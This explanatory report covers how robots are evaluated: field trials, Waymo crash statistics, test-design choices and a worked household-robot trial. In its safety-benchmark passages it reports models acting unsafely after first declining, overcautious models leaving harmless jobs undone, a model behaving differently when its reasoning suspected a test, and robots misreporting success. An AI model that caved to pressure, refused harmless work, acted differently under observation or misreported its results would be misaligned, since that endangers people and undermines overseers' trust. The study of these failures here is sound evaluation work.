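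Factory safety standards assume healthy adults who know the risks of their workplace, so they leave some questions about safety in public places unanswered. The experts therefore built test objects to represent a standing and a crouching five-year-old, a hiking pole and the leg of a charcoal grill. The Angsa robot's camera detected most of them but missed the thin, shiny grill leg in one test. A robot that knocks over a grill could scatter hot coals without touching anyone. Remote help can also introduce a danger, because the experts found that the robot moved faster under remote control than by itself, fast enough for a collision to exceed the acceptable force.

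The study did not cover daily operation, since each test lasted one day and long-term tests were out of scope. The safety experts did not assess the robots during the public phase because nobody had changed them. The interaction ratings came from the panel rather than from passers-by, most of whom kept their distance. The study is good evidence that new problems appear when a robot leaves the laboratory, but it cannot show how often they would occur in a year.

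### Humanoids at work

Companies have begun to publish figures from longer deployments, but most are totals. According to 北青网, Galbot's robots have worked for more than a year in small automated shops at about 200 sites in nearly 50 Chinese cities. The company also has almost 100 automated pharmacies, the first of which opened in September 2024 and has operated around the clock since. The article gives a total of more than a million medicines delivered, but it is unclear whether this refers to the first pharmacy or to all of them. If the first pharmacy delivered a million in about 700 days, its robot would have been busy, handling about one a minute. If a hundred pharmacies shared the work, each would have delivered about 10,000 on average since opening, and the robots would have been idle most of the time.

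Even a clear total would not show how many orders failed or how often staff had to help. A shop can run without interruption because its robot rarely fails, or because someone always fixes it quickly.

The American company Figure published more detail about its humanoids at a BMW factory in South Carolina. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025) reports that the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. That is about 156 eight-hour shifts, far longer than any contest. Figure set a target of zero interventions per shift, but the target doesn't show how many interventions occurred. The report also names the forearm as the part that failed most often, partly because of heat. Forearms also overheated on the Atlas robots in 2015, and it is still hard to fit strong motors into a narrow space and keep them cool.

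The robots at BMW did one job in one place. Household robots have much less of a track record, and some makers plan to rely on remote workers from the start. 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, and told customers that its staff could guide the robot through chores it did not know. Joanna Stern tried one for the Wall Street Journal in *I Tried the First Humanoid Home Robot. It Got Weird.* (2025). A person controlled the robot throughout, and it took about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher. 1X was open about this, but the test gave little indication of how much the robot would eventually do alone, or how long a family would have to accept a stranger looking through the robot's cameras.

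Shipment figures are an even weaker guide to how much robots are used. AgiLink, which makes robot hands, told People's Daily that it had shipped more than 20,000 units and collected over 50,000 hours of real-world data. That averages about two and a half hours per hand, though some hands probably contributed thousands of hours and most contributed none. Neither figure shows how long a hand lasts.

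### Driverless cars after the Urban Challenge

Driverless cars have the longest public record of any robot that began in competitions. If all eleven finalists in 2007 had completed the 60-mile course, they would have driven 660 miles in total. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, which Fortune published in November 2026, describes Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, about 400,000 times that distance. The company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

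Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Still, a difference this large over this distance is very unlikely to be luck, and a modest error in the comparison would not remove it. Deaths are much harder to assess. The national average is a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles, or about three over the same distance. With numbers that small, one crash more or less would change the result considerably.

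#### The construction closure

In November 2026, several Waymo cars entered a freeway section closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

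Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. If so, these events would not have added to the count of injury crashes, however long the analysis had continued. The statistic measures how often such crashes happen, but the regulator reacted to behaviour that could have caused one. The closure also exposed a risk that is smaller with human drivers. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, while one person may correctly read a road sign that another misread.

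#### What filled the years between

Google started a driverless-car project in 2009 and hired engineers who had led teams in DARPA's contests. The project became Waymo in 2016. For most of this time, a trained driver sat behind the wheel and took over when the car made a mistake, which let the engineers collect failures without a crash each time. Unlike DARPA's officials, who could clear a course and choose the traffic, Waymo's engineers had to deal with whatever the cars met, including situations that a car might encounter once in a hundred thousand miles.

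They also made the task narrower. Waymo maps an area in detail before it offers rides there, and it began its public service in the suburbs of Phoenix, where the roads are wide and it seldom rains. When it opened the service to everyone in October 2020, the cars drove only within a limited area. Waymo did not offer passengers freeway rides until November 2025, and California stopped those rides a year later. When a car's software cannot determine how to pass an obstruction, it can send a query to a remote worker, who replies but, according to Waymo, does not steer the car.

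A humanoid company can copy some of this. It can begin in one kind of shop, keep staff nearby and expand slowly, as Galbot seems to be doing. But a car has one job, and its engineers could spend years on the conditions it drives in. The maker of a household robot would have to repeat some of this work for laundry, dishes and the cat's water bowl, unless skill at one chore transfers to the next. A dropped plate is much less serious than a crash, though, so household robots may need far less than 270 million miles' worth of evidence before someone can reasonably buy one.

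### What the gap consists of

A robot has to succeed once for a video, a few times in a contest, and thousands of times in a job. It can become more reliable without gaining any new abilities, but improvement gets harder to measure as failures become rarer, because the team has to wait longer for each one.

Variety then makes the laboratory figure too high. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, told an audience in Beijing that robots can approach 100% success in controlled settings, but that performance can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change. Xinhua's report also gives Wang's idea of a breakthrough: a robot that can do about 80% of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place from simple instructions. To see how much unfamiliar conditions matter, suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of familiar jobs and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and that one job in five is unfamiliar.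 Its overall success rate is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84

and three-quarters of its failures come from the unfamiliar fifth. (The rates are invented.) Making the robot perfect at familiar jobs would raise the total only to 88%. A company that practises on its own test kitchen could therefore work for months without its customers noticing much improvement.

If a robot can recover from a failure, nobody else has to deal with it. UniX AI's robot aimed its extinguisher badly, tried again and still finished, so its first miss only delayed it. But a recovery routine can also do harm if the robot has misunderstood what went wrong. In October 2023, a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over, which is usually the right thing to do after a collision, and dragged the person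 along. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month.

That case also shows why safety has to remain separate from the success rate. Memmesheimer and colleagues argue that good results in other categories cannot make up for poor safety, and the same holds within a single job. A robot that occasionally sets itself on fire is unsafe, however well it folds shirts. Serious accidents are too rare to appear in any contest or in most trials, so testers have to look for their causes, for instance by using a chrome pipe in place of a grill.

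Cost ties several of these problems together, because a company can hide almost any weakness by paying people to help. If a robot asks for help *h* times an hour and each request takes *m* minutes, one remote worker can look after at most

60/(*h* × *m*)

robots. The policy in *Habilis-β* needed help about 26 times an hour. At two minutes per request, an assumed figure, one worker could look after a single robot and would have almost no time left over. Cartman, the warehouse robot that won Amazon's contest in 2017, needed someone about every 40 minutes, so the same worker could in theory manage twenty. In practice the number would be lower, because two robots will sometimes get stuck at once and one of them will have to wait. The first robot costs its owner a full wage on top of the hardware, even if the customer sees every order leave on time.

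## How to design an open-ended evaluation of a physical agent

An evaluation of a physical agent is open-ended if nobody fixes the set of tasks in advance and the agent chooses how to do them. Testers still have to pick specific tasks for each day of testing, but they pick from everything a user might reasonably ask for. Few tests so far are open in both respects. The Embodied First Exam lets the agent choose its method but has a fixed list of 1,156 tasks. RoboArena lets testers invent tasks, but only ones that a single arm can do at a table.

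A score in an open-ended evaluation can indicate how a robot would do on tasks it wasn't tested on. If a robot completes 9 of RoboDojo's 18 real-robot tasks, the result describes its performance on those tasks only. If the tasks are instead drawn at random from a large collection of household requests, the score is also a rough estimate of the robot's success with the rest of the collection. This works only if the testers can explain how they drew the tasks. Tasks chosen because they seemed interesting may be varied without representing any larger set.

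### What a robot can do and what it does dependably

In a best-effort test, developers may prepare the robot for the task and reset it to try again after a failure, and one successful attempt is enough to pass. Such a test supports the claim that the robot can do the task. A test of dependable performance counts every attempt under ordinary conditions, so it supports a claim about how often the robot will succeed.

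People can confuse these claims in both directions. A buyer may take one good attempt as evidence that a robot will work every day, while a safety tester may take a few failures as evidence that it can't do a task at all. Suppose a robot can open a locked medicine cabinet one time in twenty. It has a 77% chance of failing five ordinary attempts in a row, after which the tester might conclude that the cabinet is secure. If the robot tried once a day, it would more likely than not get in within two weeks.

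GPT-6 Astra's results in the Embodied First Exam showed that the gap can be large. Wang and colleagues treat the success rate with unlimited resets and full access to the simulator as an approximate upper bound. They apply this bound only to a whole set of tasks, because an agent sometimes fails a task with full access but solves it without that access.

### Who should choose the tests?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses fixed tests. It leads development of more than 50 test methods for remotely operated robots, such as those used by bomb squads, under the standards organisation ASTM International. According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, each method specifies the apparatus, the operator's procedure, how performance is measured and what counts as a fault. In one driving test, the robot follows a 24-metre line, goes around an obstacle and returns to the line.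 The tests are "not intended to surprise anybody", and NIST wants teams to practise them.

The best argument for such tests is that anyone can build the cheap apparatus and compare results across sites and years. Buyers have used the ground-robot tests to specify more than $60 million in purchases. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* also requires each robot to keep the same configuration for the whole suite, typically more than 20 tests, so a heavy arm that helps with lifting may slow the robot on sand.

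The objection to a known test is that developers can prepare for it, as they did for Amazon's first contest. Fixed tests also become less useful as policies improve. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* (2026) points out that a benchmark can no longer distinguish between policies once they all score over 90%.

NIST compensates for the narrowness of its simple tests by combining them. Robots first repeat each test by itself and then face combinations, such as reaching for objects while standing on uneven ground (NIST, 2022). This works well for a remotely operated robot, because the operator decides what to do and the robot mainly needs the reach and strength to do it. With an autonomous household robot, much of the uncertainty is about whether it will make good decisions, and a familiar apparatus hardly tests that.

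One way to get varied tasks is to let many people write them, as RoboArena does. Developers can't rehearse tasks that haven't been written yet, and a large group will think of chores that a committee would miss. But some testers will choose harder tasks than others, so an average score may reflect the testers as much as the robot. RoboArena's paired comparisons largely avoid this problem when ranking robots, but to estimate a success rate, testers need to sample tasks from a known source.

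The Freestyle format of EuRoC, a contest for manufacturing robots, fixes the procedure but lets each team propose its own goals and measures. I4MS's *EuRoC Mid-term Evaluation Event* announced that a board of external experts would read reports, watch recordings and interview the teams before deciding who advanced. The German study of a library robot and two cleaning robots borrowed this approach because the share of litter collected, a useful measure in a park, is meaningless for a robot that recommends books.

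Teams may propose measures that favour their own robots. Memmesheimer and colleagues would require a written justification for each measure and a record of every change, and would compare numbers only between similar uses. That makes a biased choice easier to spot, but a buyer still can't rank two robots that were given different tests. This limitation mattered less in EuRoC, where the organisers wanted to select promising uses as well as strong teams (Awad, Caccavale and van der Meer, 2020, *Evaluation and Selection Activities in EuRoC*).

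The most defensible way to evaluate a general-purpose household robot is to collect tasks from many people and set the rules through a shared procedure. Standard tests are still better for properties that matter in every home, such as how quickly the robot stops.

### Decisions to make before the first trial

Designing an evaluation starts with choosing the claim it will test, because the claim determines most of the other decisions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* distinguishes four levels of work that people might give a robot: a single skill, a task, a workflow of several tasks, and a standing role. The claim should specify a level, because success at one level is only weak evidence of success at the next. To be testable, it also needs a number and a population, as in "the robot completes at least half of the chores that residents request, in homes it has never entered".

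The people who would use the robot should write the tasks, and its developers should not see the tasks before the test. Someone also has to check that each task is possible. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark of safety in robot manipulation, keeps a task only if a robot can complete it safely, so that the benchmark measures the robot's choices rather than failures it could not avoid.

Testers should let the homes vary but freeze the robot's hardware, its software and any language model it uses over the internet, since a supplier might otherwise update the model partway through the evaluation. They should leave daylight, clutter and pets as they are, because customers will have them too.

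The rules for helping a robot during a test should depend on what the test is meant to show. In RoboCup's rescue league, a team can reset a stuck robot at the start of the obstacle for a two-minute penalty, according to the RoboCupRescue Robot League (2023). The league allows this so that even weak robots achieve some measurable success, which suits teams that want to learn. In a test of dependability, a reset should end the unaided attempt. Testers can let the robot continue, but should report anything it achieves after the reset separately.

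The log should record when each intervention happened, who helped, what they did, how long it took and whether the robot asked for help. Giving the robot information also counts as help. In most of the exam's task suites, the interface signals when the agent has succeeded, but a robot in a kitchen has to work out for itself that it has finished. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) also proposes measuring how quickly a person can override the robot and how complete the robot's records are.

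*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* divides success into four questions: whether the system accepted the command, whether the movement ended, whether the physical effect holds, and whether the user got what they wanted. A robot can report a successful grasp while the cup is still on the shelf, so judges should look at the room or a video. They should also not know which version of the robot they are watching.

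An automatic judge can save time if people check it on the cases that matter. In 240 runs, *SafeStage*'s judge caught 98.8% of the safety violations that human reviewers saw, and about 4% of its alarms were false. An overall agreement rate can be much less informative. In *SayDo*, a benchmark of hazards in robot control, Alt (2026) checked 50 verdicts from a language-model judge and agreed with 48. But the judge had called only three of the answers unsafe, and Alt disagreed with two of those three verdicts.

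A human reference helps readers interpret a score, but testers have to choose the right person. NIST uses an expert operator supplied by the robot's developer and sets that person's rate of work at 100%, which shows what the robot can do with a skilled operator. Having a stranger do the chore by hand, with the same instructions, shows how hard the chore is.

To prevent developers from tuning their systems to the test, testers should use each set of tasks once and withhold videos until the evaluation ends. They should also avoid making the test obvious to the robot. Alt puts one or two ordinary jobs before each hazard, because models' reasoning in early versions often raised the possibility of a test. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning did so, it acted unsafely in 24% of episodes, compared with 39% otherwise. This difference is a good reason to make hazards blend in, although it doesn't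 prove that recognizing a possible test made the model more careful, since some scenes may just look more like tests.

Testers also need a stopping rule. NIST (2021) accepts a robot after 10 repetitions without a fault, 20 with one fault or 30 with three, and describes this as 80% reliability with 80% confidence. These thresholds account for the added risk of a false positive when testers continue after a fault. A robot that is exactly 80% reliable has an 11% chance of passing after 10 repetitions, a 3% chance of passing only at 20 and a 6% chance only at 30. Its total chance of passing is therefore about one in five, as the stated confidence implies, provided that the tester decides only at those three points.

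Finally, the evaluator should gain nothing from a good result and should agree to publish a bad one. Full independence is rare. The German panel, for example, included the leaders of the three projects whose robots it tested. They knew the robots well, which is useful for choosing measures but a drawback in scoring.

### Measuring safety separately

A success rate can hide dangerous behaviour, so recent benchmarks test safety directly. In *SayDo*, Alt gave six models eleven laboratory and household jobs in which the instructions were harmless but the scene contained a danger. In one, a user asks the robot to clear a knife off a cutting board when the only free space is in a child's toy box. Alt presented each job in six ways, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. Every version gave the models the information that revealed the danger.

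The models acted unsafely in 14% of episodes in chat and 47% when they controlled the arm. With the knife, they chose the toy box in 4 of 240 single answers but in 69 of 120 step-by-step episodes. The overall rise came entirely from three models with publicly available weights, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which went from 2% to 80%. Eleven simulated jobs are too few to estimate precise rates, but the result is strong enough that a chat test alone should not be used to approve a model for robot control.

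In 73% of unsafe episodes, the models had noticed and flagged the danger before acting. Many also gave in when an operator insisted. Claude Fable 5.2 acted unsafely in 56 of 220 episodes of step-by-step control, and it had first declined in 54 of those 56. Most models that gave in did so after a simple reassurance with no new information about the danger.

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never gave in to a harmful request, but under step-by-step control they left 20% and 28% of the harmless versions of the jobs unfinished. Some of this was due to clumsiness, since across all six models more than a third of the unfinished harmless jobs followed a failed movement. Even so, a benchmark without harmless versions would not have shown that the models' caution also kept them from finishing harmless jobs.

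Refusing is also only one of several safe responses. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between proceeding, refusing, asking a question and proceeding with precautions. In tests with a sequence of images, the models could also choose to recover from a failure or hand over to a person. An answer counted as fully correct only if the response, the explanation of the risk and the next action were all correct.

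| Model | Fully correct, single image | Fully correct, sequence | Safe tasks restricted, sequence | Harmful requests accepted, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 42.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 26.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 24.1% | 26.9% | 22.8% | 5.1% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 19.6% | 9.6% | 1.8% | 83.5% |

RoboBrain2.0-7B, a model built for robots, rarely restricted safe tasks because it allowed almost everything. Models also differed in when they sought help. Claude Opus 5.5 handed 22% of recoverable failures to a person, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tried to recover by itself in 85% of the cases that needed a person. Cui and colleagues then trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples. Training raised its share of fully correct answers on sequences from 13% to 27%, but also raised its unnecessary handovers from 7% to 56%. The images came from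 generated video and no robot moved, so the benchmark tests judgement rather than execution.

A robot must be able to stop safely as well as decide to stop. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* that policies trained not to start a forbidden task could still finish it if they took over partway through. Other policies left the task unfinished but could drop what they were holding. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to hold still instead, which cut completions after a takeover to 1.3% with no recorded physical incidents. This works only when holding still is safe, which it would not be for a robot with its hand over a flame.

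Testers also have to watch the whole attempt. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes how IS-Bench, a benchmark of 161 simulated household scenarios, checks some safety conditions just before each action and others only at the end. A robot that ran an electric blender in a sink full of water and then put it back on the counter would pass a check of only the final scene.

A single score that combines chores and safety lets a robot make up for harm by doing more chores. If each chore earns one point and starting a fire loses ten, a robot that does fifteen chores and starts one fire every day still ends each day with five points. A larger penalty only changes how many chores offset a fire. Chores don't undo an injury, and the people who benefit from them may not be the ones who get hurt.

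Every useful machine carries some risk, and a robot that never moves would pass any safety test. This is a reason to set the acceptable risk before the test and compare usefulness only among robots that meet it. An overly cautious robot would still score lower because it would leave chores undone.

### Forty chores in ten homes

Suppose a company claims that its household robot, in a home it has never entered, completes at least half of the chores that residents request without help. An independent laboratory could test this as follows:

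1. The laboratory recruits ten households in one city and does not tell the company who they are. The company hands over one robot and freezes its software.
2. Each household writes down ten chores it would like done, and the laboratory draws four at random. A stranger to the home then tries each chore by hand. If the stranger can't do it, the laboratory draws another.
3. The resident and the laboratory write down what counts as finished, along with answers to questions the robot might reasonably ask. A question that the card answers is not an intervention.
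4. The robot attempts each chore five times, in shuffled order, which gives 200 trials. It keeps its memory within a home, as a customer's robot would, and the laboratory erases it before the next home.
5. The company's engineers then get half an hour per chore to make the robot succeed once, with as many resets as they like. This is the best-effort test.
6. In a separate hour, the laboratory stages three hazards and a harmless version of each, using props such as coloured water in a bleach bottle. If the robot declines, the tester insists once. The tester also tells the robot to stop while it is carrying a full cup.

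At 15 minutes per trial, including the reset, testing takes about eight hours per home. The laboratory fixes the number of trials beforehand so that nobody can stop when the results look good. It also defines a serious event beforehand, as anything that could have injured someone or started a fire if the tester had not stepped in. If one such event occurs, the robot fails the safety requirement.

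A typical log entry might read: "Home 6, putting away shopping, trial 3, minute 7. Drawer stuck, robot asked for help, remote worker moved the arm for 95 seconds, robot finished." The totals below are invented.

| Intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Remote worker moved the arm or base | 29 |
| Person in the home freed or moved the robot | 17 |
| Someone restarted the software | 12 |
| Tester stopped the robot for safety | 6 |
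| Total in 40 hours of robot work | 64 |

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Chores completed without help | 124 of 200 trials (62%) |
| Chores completed with or without help | 157 of 200 trials (79%) |
| Chores completed at least once by the engineers | 34 of 40 |
| Median time per chore | Robot 11 minutes, stranger 4 minutes |
| Unsafe actions in staged hazards | 2 of 30 |
| Harmless versions left undone | 5 of 30 |
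| Safe stops with a full cup | 9 of 10 |
| Serious events during ordinary chores | 1 in 200 trials |

The robot's unaided successes in the ten homes were 17, 15, 14, 14, 13, 12, 12, 11, 9 and 7 out of 20. An interval that treated all 200 trials as independent would run from 55% to 69%. But five attempts in one kitchen share the same awkward drawer, so the ten homes are the better sample. Their success rates have a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points, which gives

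62 ± 2.26 × 14.6/√10 = 62 ± 10

or a range of 52% to 72%. The company's claim of at least half therefore survives, though only just, and only for homes and requests like these. The results do not support a claim that the robot works in every home, since in the worst one it managed 7 of 20. They also say little about any particular chore. Even five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate of 48%.

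The report should list first attempts separately, because a robot that remembers a home may do better on later attempts there. If 22 of 40 first attempts and 27 of 40 fifth attempts succeeded, the robot may have learned something, but a difference of five could easily be luck.

The engineers' 34 chores show that the robot's body and software can do most of what people asked for. The robot mainly lacks dependability, so the company should work on that. Advertising the 34 would be misleading, as would advertising 79% without mentioning that someone had to step in about every 38 minutes. The stranger's time is a fair comparison, but the success rate isn't, because the laboratory replaced every chore the stranger couldn't do.

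Because of the serious event, the robot should not be left unattended. If it put a plastic chopping board on a hot hob and the tester had to stop it, for example, it fails the safety requirement however many chores it completed. Even 200 trials with no serious events would not have proved it safe, because the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% per chore, or about 27 serious events a year in a home that asks for five chores a day. The staged hazards provide more information about causes, but two unsafe actions in 30 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 22% for such scenes.

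A laboratory with more money should spend it on testing in more homes. With these results, doubling the number of trials per chore would narrow the margin on the success rate only from 10.4 points to about 9.7, while doubling the number of homes would narrow it to about 6.8. The laboratory will need new homes anyway once the company has fixed the problem with the hob, because the engineers have now seen all forty chores.
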